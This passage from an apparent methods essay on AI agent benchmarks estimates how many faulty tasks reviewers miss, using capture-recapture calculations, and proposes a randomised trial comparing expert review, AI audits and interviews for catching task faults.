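N = n₁n₂ / m

The two teams found 36 different faults between them (30 + 24 − 18), so about four remain.

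This estimate will be too low if some faults are much easier to find than others. Suppose there are 20 obvious faults, which each team finds 90% of the time, and 20 subtle ones, which each finds 20% of the time. On average each team finds 22 faults, and both teams find 17 of the same ones, so together they find 27. The formula gives a total of about 28, so the evaluator would think only one or two faults remain when the real number is 13.

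False alarms, by contrast, raise the estimate. If each team in the earlier example also reported six faults that do not exist, and no two of these matched, the estimate would rise from 40 to 60. Someone therefore has to confirm the reported faults before calculating the estimate.

*No More, No Less* (2026), a study of how terminal agents handle helpful and distracting information, reports how often real reviewers objected to the same tasks. Four researchers independently reviewed each of 89 tasks. At least one of them objected to 60 tasks, but all four objected to only three. If every objection was correct and every reviewer was equally likely to notice each faulty task, these figures imply that each reviewer had about a 46% chance of noticing a given faulty task, and that there were about 65 faulty tasks in total, including about five that nobody noticed. This estimate is sensitive to the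 number of tasks that all four objected to. If that number had been one instead of three, the estimated total would be 74. The reviewers also checked for things other than clarity, such as whether a distraction was really irrelevant.

Neither estimate includes faults of a kind that the reviews never expose.

### A trial against expert review and AI audits

Estimates of missed faults do not show whether interviews are worth their cost. A randomised trial could compare them with the alternatives. It might use 120 new tasks, each short enough for a person to finish in an hour, and prepare four versions of each:

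- the original
- a version revised after expert review
- a version revised after an AI audit
- a version revised after interviews

The experts could follow the procedure of OpenAI's 2024 screening. The AI auditor would read only the task definition and the grader, since no agent would have attempted the tasks yet. The three methods would be used separately, and the same authors would make all the revisions so that differences in writing skill did not affect the comparison.

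New testers would then attempt the tasks, each getting only one version of any task, chosen at random. With three testers per version, the trial would need 1,440 attempts and up to 1,440 hours. Judges who did not know which method had produced a version would examine every failure and decide whether the task or the tester was at fault. They would also examine the passes, in case a revision had made the grader too lenient.

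The main result would be the share of attempts that end in a spurious failure. With 360 attempts at each version, the trial would have a better than 80% chance of detecting a difference between 15% and 8%, if the attempts were independent. But testers who share a faulty version will tend to fail together, so a real trial would probably need more tasks.

The researchers should also run the same agents on all four versions. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that agents succeeded more consistently over repeated runs after their instructions were rewritten to make the success criteria explicit. But the pass rate can also rise because the new wording gives away the solution, so the judges should check for that too.

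The trial should also record the cost of each method. If the interviews prevent no more spurious failures than expert review, evaluators should use the cheaper method. If the two methods find different faults, a fifth version that combines both methods would show whether adding the interviews is worth the cost.
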